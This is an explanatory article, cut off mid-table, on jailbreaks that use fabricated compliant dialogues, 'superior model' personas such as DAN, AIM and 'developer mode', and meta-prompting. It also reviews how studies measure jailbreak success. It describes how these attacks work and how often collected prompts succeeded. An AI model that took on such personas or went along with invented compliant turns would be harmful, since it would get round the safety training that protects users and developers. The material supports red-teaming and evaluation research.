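# Jailbreaks by fabricated dialogues, superior-model personas and meta-prompting

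## What the three techniques are

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. People began sharing jailbreaks online as soon as OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Many jailbreaks disguise the request by translating it, encoding it or hiding it in a story. Three other techniques exploit how the model ordinarily works. In a fabricated dialogue, the attacker shows the model invented exchanges in which the assistant has already complied with harmful requests. With a superior-model persona, the attacker tells the model that it is now a different model, one that is more capable or free of restrictions. In meta-prompting, the attacker asks a model to write prompts that will get past its own safety training or another model's. The grouping comes from *LLM Jailbreaking Taxonomy* (2024), a training list from the data company Innodata,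 which puts all three under "LLM operational exploitations". Whether they have anything else in common depends on how a chat model handles its input.

### One text divided by tags

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how probable each possible next token is. A program picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* explains that chat models continue a sequence of tokens just as other language models do. The messages in a chat reach the model as one long text. Software called a chat template joins them and puts markers called role tags between them. The tags label each stretch of text as coming from the user, from the assistant (the model itself) or from the system (the developer's standing instructions, usually at the top).

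The tags also indicate how much authority the text has. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) says that a user tag marks outside text that needs a response but may be hostile, while an assistant tag marks the model's own earlier output, which it should trust and continue. System instructions outrank user messages. The basic design of a language model doesn't enforce any of this, so the model has to learn what the tags mean in training, and it may learn it badly.

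Ye and colleagues have evidence that a passage's style can outweigh the tag that labels its source. They trained simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which tag enclosed a passage, using the same text in every tag so that only the tag differed. They then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening, using gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the passages in which the model reasoned to itself scored 85 per cent on the classifier's scale for reasoning. With all tags removed, they scored 83 per cent. When the same passages were wrapped in user tags, which should have marked them as someone else's words, they still scored 85 per cent for reasoning and only 2 per cent for user text. This test covered a single conversation and measured internal activity, not behaviour, though the same team found a similar pattern in several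 models when it put user-like text inside the tags for tool output.

### What safety training adds

A model's first and longest training, on a huge body of text, produces a base model. A base model has no particular tendency to refuse and continues a harmful text much as it would a harmless one. According to *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025), developers usually then train the model on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Afterwards, they often train it on human preferences between answers, using reinforcement learning or a more direct method. Safety training is the part of this further training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

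It pulls against the rest. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, trace jailbreaks to this conflict: developers tune a model to satisfy the user's prompt and also to turn some prompts down, and a jailbreak tries to make the first aim win. The conflict has no referee inside the model. Safety training changes the model's weights, the numbers that fix how it computes, so that a refusal becomes the probable continuation of a harmful request. It remains one learned tendency among others, and the rest of the text in front of the model can strengthen or weaken it. (Many services also put separate filters around the model, which is a different kind of protection.)

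### Learning from examples in the prompt

Suppose a prompt contains three short film reviews, each followed by a label: "negative" for one that complains of a dull plot, "positive" for one full of praise, and "negative" for another complaint. A fourth review follows, with its label left blank. A capable model will fill in the label without being told what the task is. This is called in-context learning, in which the model changes its behaviour in response to examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Each example consists of a request and its answer, and is called a demonstration, or shot.

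Unlike fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, a demonstration works only while it is in the text, and the next conversation starts from the same weights as before. Innodata defines few-shot learning as giving examples in order to "fine-tune" the model, and calls the examples in a long prompt new "training" data. Taken literally, that is wrong, though in both cases the model's behaviour shifts toward the examples. It is less obvious what the model picks up from the three reviews. It could be the rule that links a review to its label, or only the layout and the fact that two words serve as labels.

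### The structure of each technique

A fabricated dialogue has the same structure as the film reviews. The attacker writes a harmful request and an answer in which the assistant complies, adds more such pairs, and ends with the request they actually want answered. The earlier exchanges need not have taken place. The technique is called few-shot jailbreaking when it uses a handful of pairs and many-shot jailbreaking when it uses dozens to hundreds. In many-shot jailbreaking, the effect grows with the number of pairs according to a power law. Innodata's few-shot example, which is hardly a dialogue, pairs nationalities with unflattering adjectives and leaves the last entry blank. Innodata reports that ChatGPT-4 completed it. In either form, the attacker supplies examples of behaviour.

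In the superior-model persona technique, the attacker tells the model that it is now some other system, describes that system (typically as unbound by rules, often as having extra powers), and then makes the request. The prompt contains no examples. The best-known family of these prompts is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". In another variant, the user poses as the head of the company that made the model and announces an upgrade. Neither prompt changes the model itself, and the technique succeeds if the model responds as the described system would.

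The term "superior model" has also had another meaning, which matters when comparing counts across papers. Learn Prompting, an online guide, used it for a prompt in which the *user* claims to be a more advanced AI that the target, as the lesser one, ought to help. Schulhoff's *Authorized User*, a page of the same guide last updated in 2025, still describes it this way. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) started from the guide's eight categories and kept the label, but its one-line definition is unclear about who is superior to whom. The nearest pattern in Yu and colleagues is "superior mode", where the model simulates a version of itself with more privileges. In Innodata's later list, the superior model is clearly the target.

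In meta-prompting, an attacker asks a model for wording that might draw out a refused answer, then submits that wording to the target, which may be the same model or another. The technique is a way of searching for wording and doesn't determine what the jailbreak says. Innodata's entry covers only asking the target model itself for such prompts and leaves attacks by one model on another to a later post. Researchers have since automated the search with an attacker model that writes prompts, a target model that answers them and a judge model that scores the results.

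A fabricated dialogue uses in-context learning in the strict sense of learning from demonstrations, because it is made of demonstrations. A persona also works through the prompt alone, but it describes a character instead of giving demonstrations. A meta-prompt may or may not contain demonstrations.

### Two routes for invented turns

A fabricated dialogue can reach a model as a pasted transcript. The attacker types the whole conversation into one message and uses ordinary words to label the supposed speakers. The chat template treats this as a single user message and puts it between one pair of user tags. A model that relied strictly on the tags would treat the transcript as a conversation quoted by the user. The findings of Ye and colleagues give reason to doubt that models are this strict, and they also list user messages that imitate the assistant's history among the known forms of jailbreak.

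Developers who call a model from their own software can also supply the invented exchanges as earlier turns. Anthropic states in its documentation that its Messages API, the interface through which programs reach the Claude models, keeps no memory between requests by default. The caller sends the full conversation every time, and the earlier assistant messages need not have come from Claude. This has ordinary uses, such as showing the model the answer format an application needs. Anthropic also offers an optional beta feature, threads, in which the interface stores the conversation for some minutes and the caller sends only what is new.

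Pasted transcripts and supplied turns differ in their tags. If a provider's software wraps every supplied message in the tag for its stated role, as chat templates do, an invented assistant turn has the same markers as a real one. Reading tags more accurately would therefore help a model resist a pasted transcript but not supplied turns. An experimental result for one route may not hold for the other.

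### Where the grouping comes from, and what it is worth

Innodata published its list of strategies on 18 July 2024 to describe how it trains its red-teamers, people who deliberately attack models to find their faults. The list has four headings, which are language, rhetoric, imaginary worlds and operational exploitations. Innodata says the strategies are based on techniques discovered by researchers and real attackers. It offers no data for the division into four, so the list is suitable as a teaching aid but not for citing as a finding.

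Much of Innodata's list resembles an earlier academic scheme. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in December 2022 and January 2023, and sorted their accounts into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Several technique names appear in both, including "unreal computing" and "opposite world". (0din's *Jailbreak Taxonomy*, another industry list, is explicitly based on this study.) Innodata's operational heading has no counterpart in the interviews. In the journal version of the study, the closest matches to the three techniques are in three different categories.

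Other researchers classified different material in different ways. Liu and colleagues classified 78 prompts from one website by the intention behind them, and Yu and colleagues classified 448 prompts from several forums and repositories. Giarrusso and colleagues drew on the literature and on 1,364 conversations in which 48 students attacked an Italian model. They built seven families, each defined by the mechanism they thought was at work. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026), a preprint from a security company, breaks an attack into functional parts.

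| Classification | Fabricated dialogue | Superior-model persona | Meta-prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innodata | operational exploitation | operational exploitation | operational exploitation |
| Liu and colleagues | no pattern of its own | privilege escalation | none |
| Inie and colleagues | language ("give examples") | fictionalizing (role-play) | stratagems |
| Yu and colleagues | no pattern of its own | virtual AI simulation | none among the prompt patterns |
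| Giarrusso and colleagues | data poisoning (many-shot) | impersonation | none |
| McHugh | privilege escalation ("alignment bypass") | privilege escalation ("alignment bypass") | none |

Some of these cells are approximate. In the interviews, "give examples" was mostly an ordinary way to fix a prompt that had not worked, and was not specifically tied to faked compliance. "Data poisoning" usually means tampering with training data, but Giarrusso and colleagues also use the term for misleading material in the conversation.

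Innodata's heading is partly right, because these techniques exploit abilities that developers want a model to have. Users show a model examples because that is often easier than describing a task, companies give their assistants names and characters, and the ability to revise a letter also lets a model revise a prompt. A developer cannot simply remove any of these abilities to prevent the jailbreaks.

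However, "exploits the way that models work" is too broad to separate one category from another, since most jailbreaks do that in some sense. For example, Innodata puts inserting special tokens in its language category. That technique aims to make a model treat input as its own output, so it depends on how chat models work at least as directly as a persona does.

The classifications disagree most about the persona, because a persona is also role play. Innodata's list has "personas" again under imaginary worlds, and claims of superuser status under rhetoric. Giarrusso and colleagues counted 331 uses of role play in the students' conversations, and in 240 of them the role was another AI. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* allows a prompt to show several patterns at once. Of its 78 prompts, 97.44 per cent involved pretending and only two did not, so nearly all of the roughly 18 per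 cent that claimed elevated privileges must have involved pretending too. *JailbreakLens* (2024), a study of the components of jailbreak prompts, found that role-play and superior-model prompts both rely on a description of the character, most often as someone free of ethical constraints.

Yu and colleagues classify simulated AIs separately from other role play, and two coders applied their whole scheme with high agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.873, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This shows that readers can tell the categories apart, but it isn't evidence that a model processes a fictional AI differently from a fictional criminal.

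Meta-prompting fits least well in this group because it is a way of producing prompts, whereas the other two are kinds of prompt. Yu and colleagues don't include it in their table of patterns, but some of the 92 users they studied asked an AI for help writing their prompts. Giarrusso and colleagues likewise treat automatically discovered attacks as a separate dimension, outside their seven families. A model asked for a jailbreak may well produce a persona or a fabricated dialogue, and a classifier that receives only the finished prompt can't identify who wrote it.

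## How a successful jailbreak is measured

Researchers score a jailbreak by its effect on the target model, no matter who wrote it. They can check whether the model refused, use a judge model to classify the answer as harmful or not, or calculate the probability that the target model assigns to a harmful answer they wrote in advance. Papers often report either of the first two measures as an attack success rate, so two such rates may measure different things.

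### Refusal and judged harm

The refusal rate is the share of requests the model refuses. A short program can estimate it by searching each answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counting every answer without one as a jailbreak. This method takes little compute and is repeatable, but it only detects the wording of a refusal. Another method uses a judge model to check, given the request and the answer, whether the answer contains the harmful material the attacker wanted.

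Suppose an attacker asks a model six times how to forge a parking permit and gets six different answers.

| Answer | Phrase search | Judge model | Would it help a forger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises and declines | refused | harmless | no |
| Apologises, then gives full instructions | refused | harmful | yes |
| Agrees, then offers only generalities | jailbroken | harmless | no |
| Explains how inspectors spot forgeries | jailbroken | harmless | no |
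| Gives full instructions | jailbroken | harmful | yes |
| Gives full instructions with a fatal mistake | jailbroken | harmful | no |

The phrase search counts four of the six answers as jailbreaks (67 per cent). The judge counts three (50 per cent), including one that the phrase search missed because the answer began with an apology. Only two of the answers would be useful. Rejecting the other answer that the judge counted would require enough knowledge of parking permits to notice the mistake.

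### How well judges match people

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) compared six automatic judges in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* to choose one for PAIR, their method of having one model write jailbreak prompts for another. They collected 100 prompts with their responses, roughly half of which were jailbreaks. Three experts labelled each pair, with 95 per cent agreement, and the team took the majority vote as the correct label.

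In the table below, the false positive rate is the share of harmless responses that a judge called jailbreaks, and the false negative rate is the share of real jailbreaks that it missed. The published percentages fit a split of 43 jailbreaks and 57 other responses. The last column shows how many jailbreaks each judge would have reported, calculated from that split.

| Judge | Agreement with annotators | False positives | False negatives | Jailbreaks reported per 100 |
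|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% | 49 |
| Classifier from the Trojan Detection Challenge | 81% | 11% | 30% | 36 |
| Rule-based classifier | 80% | 23% | 16% | 49 |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% | 27 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% | 25 |
| Classifier based on BERT | 66% | 4% | 74% | 13 |

The same 100 responses could yield a success rate from 13 to 49 per cent, depending on the judge. GPT-4 and the rule-based classifier counted the same number of successful jailbreaks, but GPT-4 mislabelled 12 responses and the classifier mislabelled 20. A success rate can look about right even when many of the individual verdicts are wrong, because false positives and false negatives partly cancel out.

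Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard, an open-source safety classifier, because they wanted others to be able to reproduce their results and thought it worse to call a harmless response a jailbreak than to miss a real one. They say it had the lowest false positive rate, but in their own figures the BERT classifier had the lowest. Llama Guard missed nearly half of the jailbreaks, and the BERT classifier missed three quarters. The comparison used only 100 responses, which is too few to rank the judges with 76, 80 and 81 per cent agreement. All six judges are old by now, and newer ones may do better. The comparison is still a good reason to distrust any ranking of attacks based on success rates from papers that used different judges.

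### Attempts and starting points

A success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Chao and colleagues count by requested behaviour. PAIR can send up to 90 prompts for one behaviour, and a single accepted response makes that behaviour a success. If each prompt had an independent 5 per cent chance of working, 90 prompts would produce at least one success 99 per cent of the time. PAIR's prompts aren't independent, since it revises them after failures, but the example shows why a rate per behaviour can be far higher than a rate per prompt. Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a false positive, which would end the search and count as a success.

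Some models answer harmful requests without any jailbreak, so a success rate needs a baseline. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, reports a "Resilience Gap", the drop from a model's ordinary safety score to its score under attack. All 39 models it tested scored lower under attack.

### The probability of one harmful answer

The third measure requires neither a judge nor a generated answer. Researchers write a harmful answer themselves, place it after the prompt and read off the probability that the model gives to each of its tokens. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these. The negative log-likelihood is the logarithm of that product with the sign reversed:

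negative log-likelihood = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token given the prompt, p₂ is the probability of the second given the prompt and the first token, and so on. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the negative log-likelihood, using natural logarithms, is 4.6. If the attacker adds demonstrations that raise the probabilities to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the product becomes 0.2 and the negative log-likelihood falls to 1.6. A lower value means that the model assigns the answer a higher probability.

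This measure can show changes that a success rate misses, which makes it useful for studying many-shot jailbreaking. A model might refuse a request in all of 1,000 attempts, both before and after an attacker adds ten fabricated exchanges. The success rate is zero in both cases, but the harmful answer may have become much more probable.

A negative log-likelihood can't be converted into a success rate. It reflects the probability of one exact wording, and the model might give the same information in thousands of others. Longer answers also tend to have lower total probabilities. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of less than one in a billion, even though each token is likely. Researchers can correct for length by averaging the negative log-likelihood over the tokens.

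A model's choice between complying and refusing may depend mostly on the first few words, and averaging doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, follow an opening token with a probability of only 0.001, because the model nearly always starts with a refusal. The total is about 28. If demonstrations teach the model the style of the answers, the probability of each later token might rise to 0.95 while the opening token stays at 0.001. The total then falls by more than a third, to about 17, although the model is no more likely to begin complying. A falling curve therefore doesn't show by itself that a model has become more willing to answer.

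### The jailbreak tax

None of these measures shows whether the answer is correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Jailbreak Tax* that human annotators and judge models may lack the expertise to judge a bomb design. Even an expert couldn't tell how much worse the design was than what the same model would have produced without safety training. The researchers avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers.

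They did this in three ways. The simplest was a system prompt that told the model not to answer questions on a subject, either biology or mathematics. They also fine-tuned models on examples of refusals. The third method relied on a model's existing safety training. GPT-4o rewrote school mathematics problems about, say, watermelons so that they involved bombs or drug trafficking but kept the same numbers and solution. As a check, the researchers made a second version with unicorns and magic potions, and kept a problem only if the target model could solve that version.

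The refusals were mostly strong before any attack. With the system prompt, Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, refused 99.6 per cent of the mathematics questions. The team then applied eight jailbreaks and calculated the "jailbreak tax", the fraction of the model's original accuracy that it loses:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy

The accuracy after the jailbreak covers only the questions on which the jailbreak worked, so an attack that rarely works can still have a low tax. For this purpose, a jailbreak works if the model gives an answer in the required format. (In one place the paper also requires the answer to be correct, but then there would be no wrong answers to count.)

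PAIR had the highest jailbreak tax, at up to 91 per cent on the school mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 70B solved 93.9 per cent of them before, so a loss of that size leaves it solving about 8 per cent. A plain system prompt instruction to answer after all restored the model's full accuracy, so making it refuse had not caused the loss. Nikolić and colleagues associate the biggest losses with attacks that substantially change the instructions, as PAIR does. They also ran PAIR instructed to change only the text around the question.

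The team tested many-shot jailbreaking with prompts containing 50, 100 and 200 fabricated exchanges on the forbidden subject. Against the 70B model with its system prompt, these worked on fewer than 20 per cent of the biology questions, but when they worked, the model kept most of its accuracy on both subjects. On the larger Llama 3.1 405B, many-shot jailbreaking and the plain counter-instruction were the only attacks that consistently preserved accuracy. For the biology questions, many-shot jailbreaking would therefore rank near the bottom by success rate but near the top by answer quality.

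The set-up may partly explain that. A fabricated exchange on a school mathematics problem is also a worked example, which can help a model solve the next problem. An attacker who invents answers to dangerous questions without knowing the right ones might not get the same benefit. Individual answers could also be badly wrong. In one case, 100 fabricated exchanges got a model to solve a problem about drug shipments in detail, but it arrived at 7 kilograms when the correct answer was 20. Like the sixth answer about the parking permit, this one complied but was wrong, and a judge that looked only for compliance would call it a success.

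Across the eight attacks, the team found no clear relation between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced accuracy. Larger models didn't lose less accuracy, and harder mathematics problems didn't lead to greater losses. Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose own safety training made it refuse 92.8 per cent of the rewritten problems, lost up to 26 per cent of its accuracy, though PAIR got an answer in over 99 per cent of cases. The study didn't test a superior-model persona as a separate attack, so its results don't show how such a persona affects the quality of answers. It also used quiz questions and school problems, and a small loss of accuracy might matter more in a long dangerous task, where one wrong step can ruin the result.

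### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

An average over many prompts can also hide a single prompt that works on most requests. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on each of four leading models, along with 500 guided by experts (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). FAR.AI called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity. Only 18 of the 1,000 random attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro were universal, but an attacker needs only one and can reuse it. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for that model costs about $278. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending the equivalent of more than $14,200. Another possible measure is the time needed to find a jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute took less than six hours to find a universal one for OpenAI's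 GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to the think tank CNAS (2026).

In autumn 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released a framework that accounts for such differences. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes it as a common method for judging attempts to get past AI models' cybersecurity safeguards. The framework has four scores, each from 0 to 3, which *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, from Tom's Hardware, explains in some detail.

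| Score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | nothing beyond existing tools and models | about as capable as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | one specific action or target | at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | an expert must steer the model | a novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | needs great expense, special access or special infrastructure | anyone can look it up |

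The severity and likelihood scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the rating. A persona prompt that thousands of people have copied would get a 3 for ease of discovery, but it would matter little if the answers gave an attacker nothing new. The top score for capability gain, like the jailbreak tax, is based on a comparison with a model without safeguards. An attack that ruins the model's accuracy should therefore score lower, however often it gets past a refusal.

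The threshold for scoring above zero on that scale rises as other tools improve. Anthropic gave an example in July 2026, when it published its own draft scale with four very similar factors. It imagined a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then because, in the example, no other tool could find the flaw. Every scanner now detects it, so the same output scores zero. Anthropic also lowers the score if a technique produces many outputs and only some work, because the attacker then needs the expertise to choose between them. Tom's Hardware calls the two scales strikingly similar but had no confirmation that Anthropic helped to write the Forum's.

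Version 1.0 of the Forum's framework is a draft open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then. The framework covers only cybersecurity, so it provides no grade for a jailbreak that yields racial abuse or instructions for a chemical weapon. A jailbreak that scores zero may still be harmful, and developers should deal with it through their usual policies.

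## Evidence from collected prompts that claim a superior model

From December 2022, ChatGPT users shared jailbreak prompts mostly on Reddit and in groups on the chat service Discord. A DAN prompt tells ChatGPT that it is now a character to whom OpenAI's rules no longer apply. CNBC covered a ChatGPT jailbreak on 6 February 2023, in an article cited by Yu and colleagues. Users numbered the versions of DAN and had reached 9.0 by 6 March. According to *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a Reddit group devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT gained 12,800 members in six months.

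Related prompts used other characters or titles. One used the name AIM, short for "always intelligent and Machiavellian", to describe a character without scruples. Another asked for a "developer mode" in which the company's content policies supposedly didn't apply.

Researchers don't agree on what kind of jailbreak DAN is. *SoK* (Rababah, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists DAN and AIM under privilege escalation, alongside the superior model. Giarrusso and colleagues describe DAN as fictional framing combined with conflicting goals. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls it elaborate role play. One paper's count of superior-model prompts may therefore leave out prompts that another paper would treat as prime examples.

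### What the prompts are made of

Prompts that claim a superior model usually combine a new identity, a denial of the old rules and a claim of authority or of an upgrade. *JailbreakLens* gives a rough idea of the proportions. It split the jailbreak prompts collected by Liu and colleagues into sentences, which three people sorted into eight types by function. The shares below come from its published counts of 281 sentences for the superior-model pattern and 530 for character role play. A prompt that uses both patterns presumably counts in both columns.

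| What the sentence does | Superior model | Character role play |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the character | 38% | 39% |
| Sets the scene | 23% | 15% |
| Gives tasks or rules to follow | 18% | 16% |
| Forbids certain responses, such as apologies | 7% | 6% |
| Specifies the content or format of the answer | 6% | 9% |
| Repeats earlier requirements | 3% | 7% |
| Holds the place for the harmful question | 3% | 6% |
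| Gives an example of the expected dialogue | 1% | 2% |

The two columns are very similar, so superior-model prompts consist mostly of the same material as other role-play prompts. The counts don't show how often the prompts claim an upgrade, because the scheme has no separate type for that claim. Since only two of the 281 sentences are examples of dialogue, learning from demonstrations can't explain much of the success of these prompts, although it is the obvious explanation for why fabricated dialogues work.

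A security researcher who worked with the *JailbreakLens* team used the tool to test which parts of a jailbreak prompt matter. He took a role-play prompt that worked well against GPT-3.5, then deleted or replaced one component at a time. Removing the character description reduced success far more than removing anything else, and he found much the same with some other prompts. After he added similar wording to a weak prompt, more than half of its attacks succeeded.

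This is closer to a controlled experiment than anything else in the work on collected prompts, but it was one expert's case study of one model, and it used role-play prompts rather than superior-model ones. The description is also sometimes a large part of the prompt, so deleting it may leave a text that no longer makes sense, as the tool's designers warn.

### Success rates in 2023

Liu and colleagues provide the most sought-after figures for superior-model prompts. They took 78 prompts from JailbreakChat, a website that collected jailbreaks for ChatGPT, and wrote 40 questions, five for each of eight uses that OpenAI prohibited. They put every question to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 with every prompt, five times each, for a total of 31,200 queries. They read the responses themselves and counted each one that broke the relevant rule as a success, but didn't grade whether the answers were correct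 or useful.

Superior-model prompts succeeded in 93.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 87.4 per cent for character role play. Only prompts that simulate a jailbreak by telling the model that it has been freed had a higher rate, at 93.5 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest that the rates are high because these prompts claim the highest level of access and usually combine that claim with pretending, which makes them more complex.

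Two of the eight scenarios, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, shouldn't be in the average because ChatGPT answered every question about them with or without a jailbreak. Liu and colleagues noticed this and drew no conclusions about those scenarios, but still included them in the overall rates for each pattern. The last column below leaves them out.

| Pattern | Prompts | All eight scenarios | Without the two unrestricted ones |
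|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated jailbreak | 2 | 93.5% | 91.3% |
| Superior model | 10 | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| Research experiment | 2 | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Character role play | 70 | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| "Sudo" mode | 2 | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Program execution | 2 | 69.0% | 58.7% |

The correction widens the gap between superior models and role play from six points to eight. However, "sudo" mode, named after the command that gives a user administrator rights on some computers, did worse than role play even though it also claims special privileges. A claim of privilege doesn't seem to be enough by itself, though two prompts are too few to be sure.

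The number of prompts in each row is inferred from the number of attempts. Five questions, five rounds and two models should give each prompt 50 attempts per scenario. Yet the paper describes a single translation prompt and reports only 25 attempts per scenario for that pattern. If every prompt had 25, the superior-model pattern's 250 attempts per scenario came from ten prompts. This fits the paper's count of 14 privilege escalation prompts out of 78.

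It also means that the rates for each pattern cover only one model's worth of runs, and it is unclear which model. They can't be for GPT-4 alone, because role play has 1,393 successes on harmful content and GPT-4 produced only 882 across all 78 prompts. Some of the other counts don't fit GPT-3.5 either. The 93.3 per cent is best read as a rough figure for ChatGPT in spring 2023.

A bigger problem with comparing the two patterns is that they overlap. Nearly all of the 78 prompts involved pretending, including at least nine of the ten superior-model prompts. Those most likely used role play, since 70 of the 78 did. If all ten did, the other 60 role-play prompts succeeded about 82 per cent of the time, and the comparison is between role play with a claim of superiority and role play without one. Even then, it doesn't isolate the effect of the claim, because different people wrote the prompts,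 which also differed in length, rules and story.

Ten prompts is also a small sample, however many times the researchers ran each one. An early version of DAN succeeded in fewer than half of attempts. Replacing a prompt that always works with one like that would lower the average success rate of a group of ten by more than five percentage points, which is most of the original gap.

The study's result for jailbreaks in general is much firmer. Outside the two unrestricted scenarios, GPT-4 gave prohibited answers to 8 of 150 plain requests, or 5 per cent, and to 66 per cent of requests with a jailbreak prompt. The rate for GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak prompt was 83 per cent. (The paper's text gives GPT-4 an overall success rate of 87.2 per cent, but its tables list that rate for GPT-3.5 and 74.6 per cent for GPT-4.) In spring 2023, copying a prompt from a public website was enough to get past the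 leading model's safety training most of the time.

### Was there an arms race?

Liu and colleagues also compared four versions of DAN. They tried each version 200 times, but 50 of those attempts were in the two unrestricted scenarios and would have succeeded without DAN.

| Version | Date given | Successes out of 200 | Out of the 150 restricted attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN 5.0 | 25 February 2023 | 93 | 43 (29%) |
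| DAN 7.0 | 25 February 2023 | 196 | 146 (97%) |
| DAN 8.6 | 25 February 2023 | 197 | 147 (98%) |
| DAN 9.0 | 6 March 2023 | 200 | 150 (100%) |

They read this as an arms race in which OpenAI gradually learned to recognise and block the older versions, so users wrote new ones. That may well have happened, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. Three of the versions have the same date, which is more likely to be when someone added them to a website than when people wrote them. Nearly all the improvement is between 5.0 and 7.0, and the last three versions are so close to the maximum that their order means little.

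The researchers tested all four versions in the same period, so their results can't show whether DAN 5.0 did badly because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to resist it or because it had never been as good. To tell these apart, someone would have to test the prompt on the model as it was when the prompt first appeared, and again after an update.

Shen and colleagues come closer to that, because they measured how jailbreak prompts performed as ChatGPT changed. After OpenAI's release of 6 November 2023, about 71 per cent of the prompts succeeded less than a tenth of the time, which the researchers took as a sign of an unannounced safeguard. Rewording a small part of the most effective prompts raised their success rate again, from under half to well over three quarters. So OpenAI did respond, but its response seems to have depended partly on the exact wording of known prompts.

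In the *JailbreakLens* case study, an expert plotted keywords by the results of the prompts containing them. "DAN" and "AIM" both lay close to full refusal, and he concluded that GPT-3.5 had been trained to guard against them. Prompts with those names did tend to fail, but the names may not have been the reason. Still, a prompt succeeded in all 200 attempts in one study, and a later study found that the model mostly refused prompts from the same family.

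### A larger collection

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in two open datasets. JailbreakChat, the only source for Liu and colleagues, supplied 79 of the 1,405 jailbreaks among them, or fewer than 6 per cent, so the 93.3 per cent figure comes from a small part of the jailbreaks in circulation.

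Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreak prompts, 632 did so only once. Another 28 accounts posted them over more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. Until August 2023, most of the jailbreaks appeared on Discord and Reddit. From September, websites that collect prompts supplied more than three quarters. Jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens, one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts. The researchers identified 131 communities of jailbreak prompts using graph-based community detection, which treats items as points in a network and looks for closely linked groups. They inferred the attack strategies from phrases that occurred together within these communities. Jailbreak prompts often combined several strategies, including privilege escalation and deception.

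The team tested jailbreaks on six models with 107,250 questions in 13 forbidden areas. The five most effective prompts succeeded 95 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days, though this doesn't prove that it worked throughout. The averages by subject have the same weakness as those of Liu and colleagues. Political lobbying came out as the easiest area, with a rate of 85.5 per cent, but it is one of the two areas where ChatGPT had turned out to have no restrictions. One of the six models, Dolly, answered 85.7 per cent of the forbidden questions without any jailbreak, which raises any average that includes it.

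### People share the prompts that worked

Both collections depend on what users chose to post and how they labelled it. Visitors to JailbreakChat could vote on how well each prompt worked. Shen and colleagues mostly relied on tags such as "Jailbreak", and one Reddit group had a single tag for "Bypass & Personas". When the researchers checked a sample of 400 prompts by hand, three people agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks. This check confirms that the prompts were jailbreak attempts, but the collections still leave out attempts that people abandoned without posting.

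Suppose 1,000 people each write a persona prompt and 100 people each write a translation prompt. Ten prompts from each group work, and the people who wrote them post them online. A researcher who collects these posts will find that the two techniques are equally common and that both nearly always succeed, although a translation prompt was ten times as likely to work. The success rate of shared prompts is useful to a developer who wants to know what a person can copy from the internet, but it doesn't measure how well a technique works for someone writing a new prompt, because people mostly share the prompts that worked.

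The popularity of a technique is just as hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues point out that pretending takes less skill than a translation trick, which requires knowledge of two languages. Many people may have written personas because they were easy to write or because they had seen DAN. Researchers who test a famous prompt months later may also underestimate how well it worked when it was new, because the prompts were public and OpenAI could train against them.

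### A challenge that recorded the failures

Giarrusso and colleagues avoided part of this problem in their red-teaming challenge by keeping every conversation, whether or not it succeeded. Each of the 48 students had two hours and worked on one of three groups of tasks, which ranged from drawing out biased statements to extracting a hidden word. Of the 1,364 conversations, 185 (13.6 per cent) succeeded.

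| Technique family | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning (including many-shot) | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
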